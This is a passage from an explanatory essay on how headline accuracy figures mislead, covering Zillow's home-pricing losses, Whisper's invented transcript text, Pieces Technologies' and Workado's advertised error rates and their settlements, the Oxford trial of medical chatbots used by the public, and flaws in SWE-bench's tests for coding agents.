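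The reported acceptance rates leave it unclear whether adverse selection affected Zillow's purchases. Inman (2021) reported an employee in southern California as saying that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives had wanted 50% to 60%. But Barton told investors that only about 10% of serious sellers had accepted. The two figures may refer to different periods or different stages of the process. Even the lower one is compatible with adverse selection, because the 10% could be the owners whose homes Zillow had overvalued most.

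Buchak and colleagues argue that conditions in 2021 favoured adverse selection. In June 2021, the typical home found a buyer in under 30 days in 67% of US metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. When an ordinary sale is that quick, an owner with a good home has little reason to sell to an iBuyer at a discount. But an owner whose home has hidden flaws may be thrilled with a price based on the average home, Amit Seru, one of the researchers, said in an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business. In the researchers' simulation of such a market, about 80% of the homes that an iBuyer bought believing them to be sound had hidden flaws. The simulation also predicts that iBuyers would buy very few homes, whereas Zillow bought more than ever. Buchak and colleagues decline to speculate about why.

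Zillow's competitors also used algorithms to price homes in the same market, but they appear to have reduced their purchases in late 2021. Two of them reported record revenues for the third quarter, according to the Wall Street Journal, and stayed in business when Zillow left. Their survival suggests that the market alone did not force Zillow to close its programme, though it does not show that they had solved the pricing problem, since both made net losses. Zillow also had a profitable website to rely on, and Barton said that the home-buying business would have needed to become far larger, with much more capital at risk, to be consistently profitable.

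The best-supported explanation for Zillow's losses is that the company misjudged how prices would move while it was buying homes at record speed and struggling to resell them. Zillow's own statements establish all three points. Offers above the model's price probably added to the losses, but nobody outside Zillow knows by how much. Adverse selection is well documented among iBuyers, and the fast market of 2021 may have strengthened it, but its share of Zillow's losses is also unknown.

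An analyst could use Zillow's internal records to separate these causes. The analyst would need the model's estimate, the final offer and the eventual sale price for each home, including homes whose owners declined the offer and sold to someone else. A forecasting error would make the estimates too high for both groups of homes, while adverse selection would make them higher relative to sale prices for the homes Zillow bought than for the others. The difference between estimate and offer would show how much the managers had added. A trial might have made such records public, but Stempel (2026) reported in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* that Zillow had agreed in October 2026 to pay shareholders $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, subject to a judge's approval.

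## Accuracy rates quoted to buyers of transcription, clinical summary and AI-detection tools

Zillow published separate error rates for listed and unlisted homes, so readers could pick the one that fitted their task. Buyers of software that transcribes speech, or summarises or classifies text, often see a single percentage. For OpenAI's transcription model Whisper, that percentage was the share of words the model got wrong, from which buyers could learn little about the sentences it sometimes invents. Pieces Technologies advertised a rate of severe errors so low that few hospitals could have checked it. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, based on a test that used a different kind of text from its customers'.

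### Word error rate and invented sentences

The standard score for transcription software is the word error rate (WER). A tester lines up the software's transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the software replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I). If the correct transcript has N words,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Every wrong word counts the same, whatever it means. In this made-up example, a patient speaks 16 words and two programs make four errors each.

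| | Text | WER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken | I took the tablets on Monday and then I went to see my sister in town. | – |
| Program A | I took tablets Monday and I went see my sister in town. | 25% |
| Program B | I took the tablets on Monday and then I went to see my sister in town. She hit me twice. | 25% |

Program A's transcript is clumsy but harmless. Program B's describes an assault that the patient never mentioned, and nothing in the text would make a reader suspicious.

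OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 with experiments showing it was more accurate than competing products. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it for hallucinations, meaning text with no basis in the recording. The researchers used interviews with 437 Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so they looked for transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than what the person had said, then checked these by hand.

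Whisper was confirmed to have invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Most of these segments had invented text in both runs, so 312 transcripts were faulty, or 1.2% of the total. The rest of each transcript was often highly accurate. Whisper correctly transcribed one speaker's account of calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, then added a sentence about a blood-soaked stroller. The count is probably too low, because the method missed any invented text that was identical in both runs.

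The researchers judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%. Language that suggests a false authority, including web addresses and phrases such as "Thank you for watching!", appeared in 8%. At least 30% of the transcripts would still count as harmful without this last category, which includes stray sign-offs that some readers would call harmless.

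That is one harmful invention in about 220 transcripts. The segments averaged 14 words, so if each invention adds ten words, together they raise the word error rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. A developer could easily offset that by correcting a few common mishearings. But as Koenecke and colleagues point out, a reader can work out that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", whereas an invented quotation can permanently change the reader's view of the speaker.

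Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for other speakers, and the difference persisted when the researchers matched the groups on age, education and other characteristics. They suspect that pauses are part of the cause. Whisper works somewhat like a chatbot, producing text that is likely to follow what it has already written, and background noise gives it little information to work from. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the others. In the researchers' statistical model, a difference of that size raises the odds of invented text by about 28%. Pauses may not be the whole explanation, because aphasia itself was associated with a further 44% increase, though this could be due to chance.

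When the researchers reran the 187 segments through Whisper in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. An update the month before probably explains the improvement. They also reran 250 randomly chosen segments and found one new case of invented text, but that sample is too small to show how far the overall rate had fallen.

The researchers ran the 187 segments through products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. They found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. This comparison favoured the competitors, because the researchers had picked the segments on which Whisper failed, and another product might have failed on different ones. More recent evidence suggests that the problem is wider. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four speech models from other developers produced text for 25% to 36% of recordings that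 contained only noise. These recordings were assembled to test the paper's own model, which produced text for 4.5% of them, so the set may be unusually hard for the other four.

### Recordings without speech

The word error rate (WER) is undefined for a recording in which nobody speaks, because it divides by the number of words spoken. A benchmark made up of speech therefore leaves such recordings out, but a microphone in a clinic will pick up plenty of silence and noise.

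Estimates of how often Whisper invents text for recordings without speech vary widely. Barański and colleagues (2025), cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found that the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same version on a different test set. Neither figure predicts the rate at a particular clinic, which depends on the length of the recordings and probably on the kind of noise.

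*Calm-Whisper* (2025) gives the clearest evidence that the usual score, word error rate (WER), misses text invented over non-speech audio. Its modified version of Whisper invented such text at least 80% less often and was no less accurate on speech. Two versions can therefore have practically the same WER even though one invents this text five times as often.

The fault could also spread to other transcription models, because developers have trained some of them on Whisper's output, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out. But *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that one of these models, Distil-Whisper, invents less text on long recordings than Whisper itself.

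### From transcript to medical note

Hospitals have used this kind of transcription software in patient care. Koenecke's summary of *Careless Whisper* (2025) cites an Associated Press report on an AI transcription tool in hospitals that "invents things no one ever said". Healthcare Brew (2024) warned that such errors could misrepresent patients with irregular speech and leave inaccurate assessments in their records. The 1.4% is not an error rate for medical consultations, because the 2024 study used research interviews. The study also did not examine harm to patients.

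An AI scribe transcribes a doctor's consultation and then uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft note. Either step can introduce an error, and a doctor who reviews the note may have only her memory to check it against.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* measures errors in the second step. Clinicians examined 12,999 sentences that language models had written about 450 simulated consultations. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The hallucination rate is per sentence, and the share of notes affected would be higher. If each consultation produced one note, notes averaged about 29 sentences, with one invented sentence for every two or three notes. If the errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one.

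These figures combine 18 set-ups of varying accuracy. The researchers refined the instructions and the order of steps, which reduced major errors to below the rates that earlier studies had reported for human note-takers. A well-designed scribe may plausibly match a busy doctor, but a fair test would have both write notes on the same real consultations. TORTUS, which sells an AI scribe, has built the evaluation method into its product.

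Even counting inventions requires judgement. Abridge, another maker of AI scribes, notes that many statements in a draft are borderline inferences, because clinical conversations leave room for interpretation. For example, if a patient says she "stopped the tablets last week", a draft might state that she stopped because of side effects. One reviewer may call this an invention, while another may think the rest of the conversation supports it.

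### Pieces Technologies and the rule of three

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. In August 2023, it announced that the software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1% (1 in 1,000), which it guaranteed by contract (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The announcement did not define "severe" or state how many summaries anyone had checked. The company later advertised a rate below 1 in 100,000.

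A simple calculation shows how much evidence such a claim requires. Suppose severe errors occur at a rate p and are independent of one another. The chance of finding none in n summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who finds none can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which this chance is 5%. For small p, that value is

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, a tester needs about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support a claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If she finds one, she needs more.

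| Severe errors found | Summaries needed for "below 1 in 1,000" | Summaries needed for "below 1 in 100,000" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 |

If a clinician takes five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, checking 3,000 summaries takes 250 hours, which a large hospital could manage. Checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one clinician.

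Pieces had produced enough summaries to support its later claim, but a summary counts as evidence only if somebody has checked it. In the 2023 announcement, a hospital executive pointed to how few edits clinicians had made. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because doctors don't correct errors they don't notice. If reviewers notice only half of all severe errors, the number of checked summaries needed to support the claim doubles to 600,000.

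The summaries are also not independent. The company had written about 14 per patient, and an error in Monday's summary may well reappear in Tuesday's, so it may be safer to count patients. Even if none of the 72,000 patients had a severe error in any summary, the rule of three would support only a rate below 1 in 24,000 patients.

A pilot at Stanford shows what a feasible review can establish. For ten weeks from August 2025, 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received AI-written discharge summaries every morning, according to Stanford (2026). epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the doctors used the AI's text in their final notes for 57% of 384 discharges. Of 100 summaries with detailed safety feedback, 88 had no potential for harm, one was likely to cause moderate harm, and none was likely to cause severe harm or death. This is good evidence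 that severe errors were uncommon in the pilot, but by the rule of three, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as 3%, which is 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised.

### The Texas settlement

In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces, whose software was in use at at least four major Texas hospitals. The press release (Texas Attorney General, 2024) says the company's error rates were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". Elsewhere it states more firmly that Pieces made deceptive claims, but it gives no error rate from the state's own investigation.

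The company denied any violation and paid no penalty. Under the five-year agreement, it must explain what any advertised accuracy measure means and how it calculated the figure. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that the company may instead rely on evidence from a third party. It must also tell customers about known or foreseeable risks, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*.

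Pieces told the journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the press release misrepresented the agreement, which did not mention safety. It said the rate came from an independently developed system that classifies errors by severity, and that the industry has no common system for such summaries.

Pieces has a point, because the state never published evidence that the rate was wrong, and no court decided the question. But the lack of a common scale is also a reason to tell buyers which scale a figure uses. Suppose 100,000 summaries contain 500 invented statements, and the vendor's scale classes one as severe. The vendor can truthfully report a severe rate of 1 in 100,000, even though a nurse may find an invented statement in one summary out of 200. A hospital needs both rates to judge how carefully its staff must read the summaries.

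The product stayed in use after the settlement. MetroHealth, the Cleveland health system that had run the sepsis trial, chose Pieces as a supplier in 2025. By then the software had written more than 6.7 million summaries. Smarter Technologies bought the company in September 2025, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

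### Workado's AI-text detector

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, offered a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool mainly to marketers, students and other writers, and for a time sold unlimited use for $49 a month. On its website, Workado claimed that the tool was 98% accurate, or 98.3% in some places, and that its training text included blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

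The *Complaint* from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, gives a different account of the model. Students in Norway built it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online as "RoBERTa-academic-detector". They trained it on abstracts of research articles, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado neither built nor retrained the model and, according to the FTC, never tested it on the marketing text its customers typically submitted. Workado also advertised the model as able to detect text from GPT-4, Claude and Bard, although the students had not trained it on text from any of them.

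The students had tested the model on other kinds of text as well and published the results. Workado used the figure for academic text.

| Test by the model's developers | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy on academic text, as Workado advertised it | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of non-academic AI-written text identified | 53.2% |

The last figure is the one most people heard. The FTC announced it in April 2025 as an accuracy rate of 53%, but the complaint shows that it is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it caught. If both non-academic figures come from the same test, and half of its texts were AI-written, the model must have classified about 96% of the human-written texts correctly, because the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%.

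The complaint compares the detector to a coin toss. This is fair for a marketer who submits only AI-written drafts to see whether a detector would catch them, since only the sensitivity matters to her. The comparison is too harsh for a teacher who has both human-written and AI-written essays. A coin would flag half of the honest essays, while the model would flag about 4%. That still means about 40 false accusations for every 1,000 honest essays, and the model would miss nearly half of the AI-written ones.

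These figures may not match what Workado's customers experienced either. The complaint cites no test on customers' own texts, which may have been easier or harder to classify than the students' non-academic samples.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled that its advertising was deceptive. But the public evidence is stronger than in the Texas case. The complaint reproduces the advertisements, and both the high score and the low ones it cites come from results the model's developers had published. Workado could have found the problem by reading the rest of those results.

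The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The vote was 3–0. Workado may not make claims about the effectiveness of any AI detector unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them, and it must email customers about the settlement. The order does not include a fine.

According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), what counts as reliable evidence is still unsettled, but it will probably have to include information about how the developer trained and tested the model. The FTC's proposed *Decision and Order* (2025) supports this by requiring Workado to keep records of how it prevented overlap between training and test data, and of why the test data suited the product's expected uses. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) also describes a duty to post a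 summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The FTC's list of the final order's main terms does not include that duty, so customers may still have to ask which texts an accuracy percentage is based on.

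## Medical chatbots tested alone and with members of the public

Testers can mark a chatbot's answers to medical questions as right or wrong without involving patients. But a chatbot for the public is useful only if people without medical training describe their problem well enough, recognise the useful part of the reply and act on it. The randomised University of Oxford trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed measured how much of a model's accuracy remains after these steps.

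### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,298 adults in the UK, recruited between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed which of five courses of action was right: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers combined these lists into an answer key.

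Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 responses.

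The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same two questions. On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in under 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users', which implies a rate of around 45% for the control group. The article's abstract understates this result by describing the chatbot users as "no better than the control group". The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is five to six percentage points, so the trial does not rule out a small benefit or harm.

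After the test, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

### Where the right answers were lost

The researchers searched the conversations for the conditions the chatbots had mentioned, so readers can trace the right answers from one step to the next.

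| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone and highest in conversation with users, although the differences in the second row are small enough to be due to chance. A deployer who chose between these models using only the scores from testing them alone would have learned little about how they would do with users.

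The first loss, from about 95% to 69% on average, occurred between the participant and the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of these. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. Two focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia", and one conversation included both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

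In the most extreme example, two participants used GPT-4o for the brain haemorrhage scenario, in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the second to seek emergency care.

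The participant left out the headache's sudden onset, which is a typical sign of this kind of bleed. A doctor would have asked how the headache began, but GPT-4o recommended self-care without finding out. The first message should have been alarming even without that detail, because the three symptoms it listed can also indicate meningitis, another emergency.

The second loss, from 69% to under 34.5%, was larger and occurred after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. On average, the chatbots suggested 221 conditions per 100 conversations, about 75 of them relevant, and the participants listed 133, about 51 of them relevant. If the participants had picked 133 of the chatbots' suggestions at random, about 45 would have been relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at telling relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones.

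Part of this second loss may come from the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct if any condition it listed was relevant and did not penalize wrong ones. A participant who copied out every suggestion would have scored about 69% on average without understanding any of them. The rule may also inflate the models' scores when they work alone, because a model can easily list five or six conditions, whereas participants listed 1.33 on average. If each listed condition has an independent 40% chance of being relevant, an answer with one condition is correct 40% of the time and an answer with five is correct 92% of the time.

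The course of action is a fairer comparison, because both the models and the participants had to choose one option. The gap here was much smaller, with the models alone right in 56% of cases and participants in all four groups together in 43%. Random guessing would give 20%. Even when tested alone, the models did not choose the right level of care in nearly half of cases, so their medical knowledge was less useful than the 94.9% suggests.

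### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the models on the 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored under 20%.

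An exam question supplies the findings a doctor would want, in medical language, with the right answer among the options. It tests what a model does with complete information and leaves out both steps at which the trial's participants lost right answers. The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than the difference in scores, because some scenarios had very few matching questions. Only six were on tinnitus, so one more correct answer would raise that score by 17 percentage points.

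Exam scores can also overstate a model's performance when no layperson is involved. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which models that did well on licensing exams performed up to 15% worse on data from real hospital patients.

Simulated patients are meant to be a more realistic test. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models. They ran 300 of these conversations.

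| | Model alone | With simulated patients | With participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

A developer who ran the simulation would have seen accuracy in identifying conditions fall by a third in conversation. But the simulation underestimated that loss and showed none of the loss in accuracy on the course of action.

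Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher on choosing the course of action, real participants scored only two to three points higher. For identifying conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never, while real people varied.

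This is unsurprising given how the simulation works. One model plays every patient, so the patients all write in much the same way. The model is also given the whole scenario and is less likely than a person to forget the stiff neck. Although it is instructed to act like a layperson, it has the medical knowledge to recognise a good suggestion. A simulation with more varied and forgetful patients might match real users more closely, but a developer could confirm this only by testing with real users too.

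### Objections to the trial

The participants were acting out scenarios for £2.25 each and had nothing at stake, so they may have put in less effort than someone with a real headache. They also knew only what the scenario contained. A real patient can tell a chatbot whether the pain gets worse when she bends over, but a participant whose scenario did not mention this could only guess. This may have put the chatbot groups at a disadvantage, because reading a web page does not involve answering questions. On the other hand, real patients may be frightened or confused, and the doctors had written the scenarios so that the right course of action would be obvious to a trained professional. Chatbots could therefore be more or less accurate in actual use than in the trial, and the trial cannot show which.

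The result is less damning than it sounds because the control group could use the search engines and NHS pages that people already use. The trial therefore does not show that a chatbot is worse than no help at all, and someone without access to a reliable health website might benefit more from one. But the comparison is the right one for a health service considering a chatbot for the British public, who would otherwise use the web.

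The remaining objection is that all three models dated from 2024. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people would do better with them. The low scores in conversation leave a lot of room for improvement. A model that asked better questions and gave a single clear recommendation could address both losses, but a higher exam score would not show that a model did either of these things.

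### Chatbots that interview the user

No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford design with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a much larger Google study of people with real symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots between June 2025 and April 2026. The chatbots differed in their instructions. One, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, was told only to stay on health topics, and it let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these asked standard questions that doctors learn to ask, and two chose their own.

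The researchers counted a chatbot as right if its first five diagnoses included the one that the user later reported receiving from a clinician. The interviewing chatbots were 28% more accurate on average than the one led by the user. The two with standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases and the two with free questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the 28% is a relative difference, the chatbot led by the user was right in a little under 60% of cases.

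This is good evidence that interviewing users can reduce the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial. It also shows that the design of a conversation can matter as much as the choice of model, and an exam score for the model would not measure the effect of that design.

There is much less evidence on the second loss, which occurs after the chatbot has mentioned a relevant condition. Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford result largely to incomplete or misleading information from users, but the second loss was the larger one in that study. In their own study, they scored the chatbot's list of five diagnoses, not what users concluded from it or did next. A list of five may even make the choice harder, since the Oxford participants chose badly among an average of 2.21 conditions.

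Only 1,228 of the users, or 9%, reported a diagnosis from a clinician. They were similar to the other users in sex, age and weight, but people who see a doctor may have clearer or more serious symptoms than people who don't. The chatbot's diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, but these clinicians could not ask their own questions, as they would in an ordinary consultation.

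Google has tried another system, AMIE, in an actual clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the supervisors who watched every conversation never had to stop one. The study had no control group. Patients were also supposed to discuss AMIE's list with their doctor, so the list may have influenced the final diagnosis that the researchers used to check it.

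Newer systems seem to narrow the gap when they ask the questions. It is still unknown whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot than with a search engine.

### Judging urgency

Choosing the right level of care was the models' weaker skill in the Oxford trial, and a test of a newer product suggests it remained difficult. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), researchers at its medical school in New York published the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health the following month.

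The researchers used 60 case descriptions written by clinicians and varied each in 16 ways, which gave 960 responses. The American Academy of Family Physicians article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the chatbot did well on cases of intermediate urgency but recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases.

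Suppose 1,000 people consult such a tool, of whom 20 have an emergency and 600 have a problem that can wait. At these rates, about 10 of the 20 would get advice to wait too long, and 390 of the 600 would get advice to seek care sooner than necessary. A hospital would notice the people who came in too early, but delaying care in an emergency is more dangerous.

These rates may not apply to real users. The 960 responses came from only 60 cases, so a few unusual emergencies could strongly affect the 52%. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the measured failure to how the researchers posed the cases. The title of earlier versions blamed the format and not the model's capability. Both the format and the model's capability may have contributed. But if the format matters this much, a good result in one format would be equally weak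 evidence that the tool is safe.

### A study of 300,000 interactions

Trials with real patients are still rare. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a review that found only 19 prospective randomised trials with real-world data among 4,609 studies of language models in medicine up to late 2025.

One apparent exception is a study that Bengio and colleagues mention in the International AI Safety Report 2026. They write that models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting. That number is close to the number of calls in an evaluation by Hippocratic AI, a company that sells AI agents for phone calls with patients. In *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, the company's chief medical officer, Bhimani (2025), reports that 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians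 evaluated 307,038 calls with its system.

If this is the study in question, the phrase "real interactions" is misleading. Hippocratic AI's chief executive describes them in a company announcement as "test calls" by clinicians hired to test the product, and counts calls with patients separately. The clinicians made about 49 calls each on average. Such a test can find many unsafe answers before launch, and this one is far larger than most. But nurses and doctors know which symptoms to mention and can recognise bad advice, so their calls do not show how the system performs with the people the Oxford trial studied.

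### Assistants for clinicians

The gap between a chatbot's performance alone and its performance with a user can persist even when the user is a clinician, who can supply better information and judge the reply. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Some radiologists similarly gained little from detection software.

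Results from Kenya are more encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an assistant called AI Consult, used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics with 400,000 visits a year. Clinicians with the assistant made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to physicians who rated the visits. Penda estimates that using it in all its clinics would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors a year. That would lower the rate from roughly 35 diagnostic errors per 100 visits to 29.

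The way Penda introduced AI Consult, which marks serious concerns in red, seems to have been important. After Penda made the tool more reliable and began actively promoting its use, the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved fell to 20% among clinicians who had it, but stayed at 40% among the others. A test of the model's answers would not have predicted the drop, which depended on whether clinicians responded to those answers.

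History-taking improved the most, with errors falling by 31.8%. If the raters relied on the written record, some of this drop may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Fewer errors also do not necessarily mean healthier patients, particularly if many of the errors were minor.

Raman and colleagues describe another trial in which the result depended on the outcome measured. An AI assistant led health workers to reconsider their diagnoses and the tests they had ordered, and the workers preferred the notes written with its help. But they became no better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them.

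## Coding agents and the SWE-bench scores

SWE-bench grades coding agents, which are language models that can open files, run commands and edit code on their own. It runs their code and checks the result, which should make them easier to grade than a medical conversation. Its scores became the usual evidence that a model could do a programmer's work. But some of its tests reject working code, and others pass code that a project's own developers would refuse. Coding agents have improved greatly since the first SWE-bench results, but these flaws make it harder to tell what a score means.

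### From a resolved issue to a graded task

Many open-source projects publish their code on GitHub. A user who finds a fault or wants a new feature files an issue. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, often with tests to check that it works. The project's maintainers review it and, if they approve, merge it into the official code.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built a benchmark from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each one's tests with and without its code change, and kept those where at least one test failed without the change and passed with it. This left 2,294 tasks.

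The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. The code averages 438,000 lines. The agent must write a patch, a set of edits that resolves the issue, without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the human fix. It also runs tests that passed before, typically about 50, to check that the patch broke nothing else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. Claude 2, the best model in 2023, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

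Developers wrote the SWE-bench tests to check their own changes, not to grade other people's solutions. A maintainer would review whatever the tests didn't cover. In 60% of the tasks, the result depends on a single test. A correct patch that differs from the original may therefore fail, and a faulty one may pass.

### The Verified set

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Developers flagged 61.1% of the 1,699 tasks because the tests might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% because the issue was too vague.

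In one task, the machine-learning library scikit-learn was ignoring one of its own settings. To pass, a patch had to display a warning in the exact words the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on them, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose on tasks of similar difficulty, so removing unfair tasks explains part of the increase.

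The developers rated how clear each issue was and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. They could report other problems, such as tests that were too easy to pass, only in a free-text field. The screening therefore mainly removed flaws that made scores too low.

The 500 tasks were also small. The developers estimated that 196 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 required changes to only one or two lines.

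Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that SWE-bench Verified scores soon became a standard figure in launch posts and sales presentations. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% and reorganises a team, believing the model can handle incoming bug reports. The chief information officers surveyed by Andreessen Horowitz also used external benchmarks, but only as a first filter.

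OpenAI also used the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking whether its models could pose catastrophic risks. Buyers lose most when a score is too high, because the tool disappoints, but in a safety assessment a score that is too low is more dangerous, because the company may release a model that is more capable than it believes.

### What maintainers would accept

The maintainers who run a project can reject a patch even if it passes the tests. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a study of how often maintainers would accept such patches. METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, a documentation generator, and pytest, a testing tool.

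The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for 95 of the Verified tasks. The oldest model was from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

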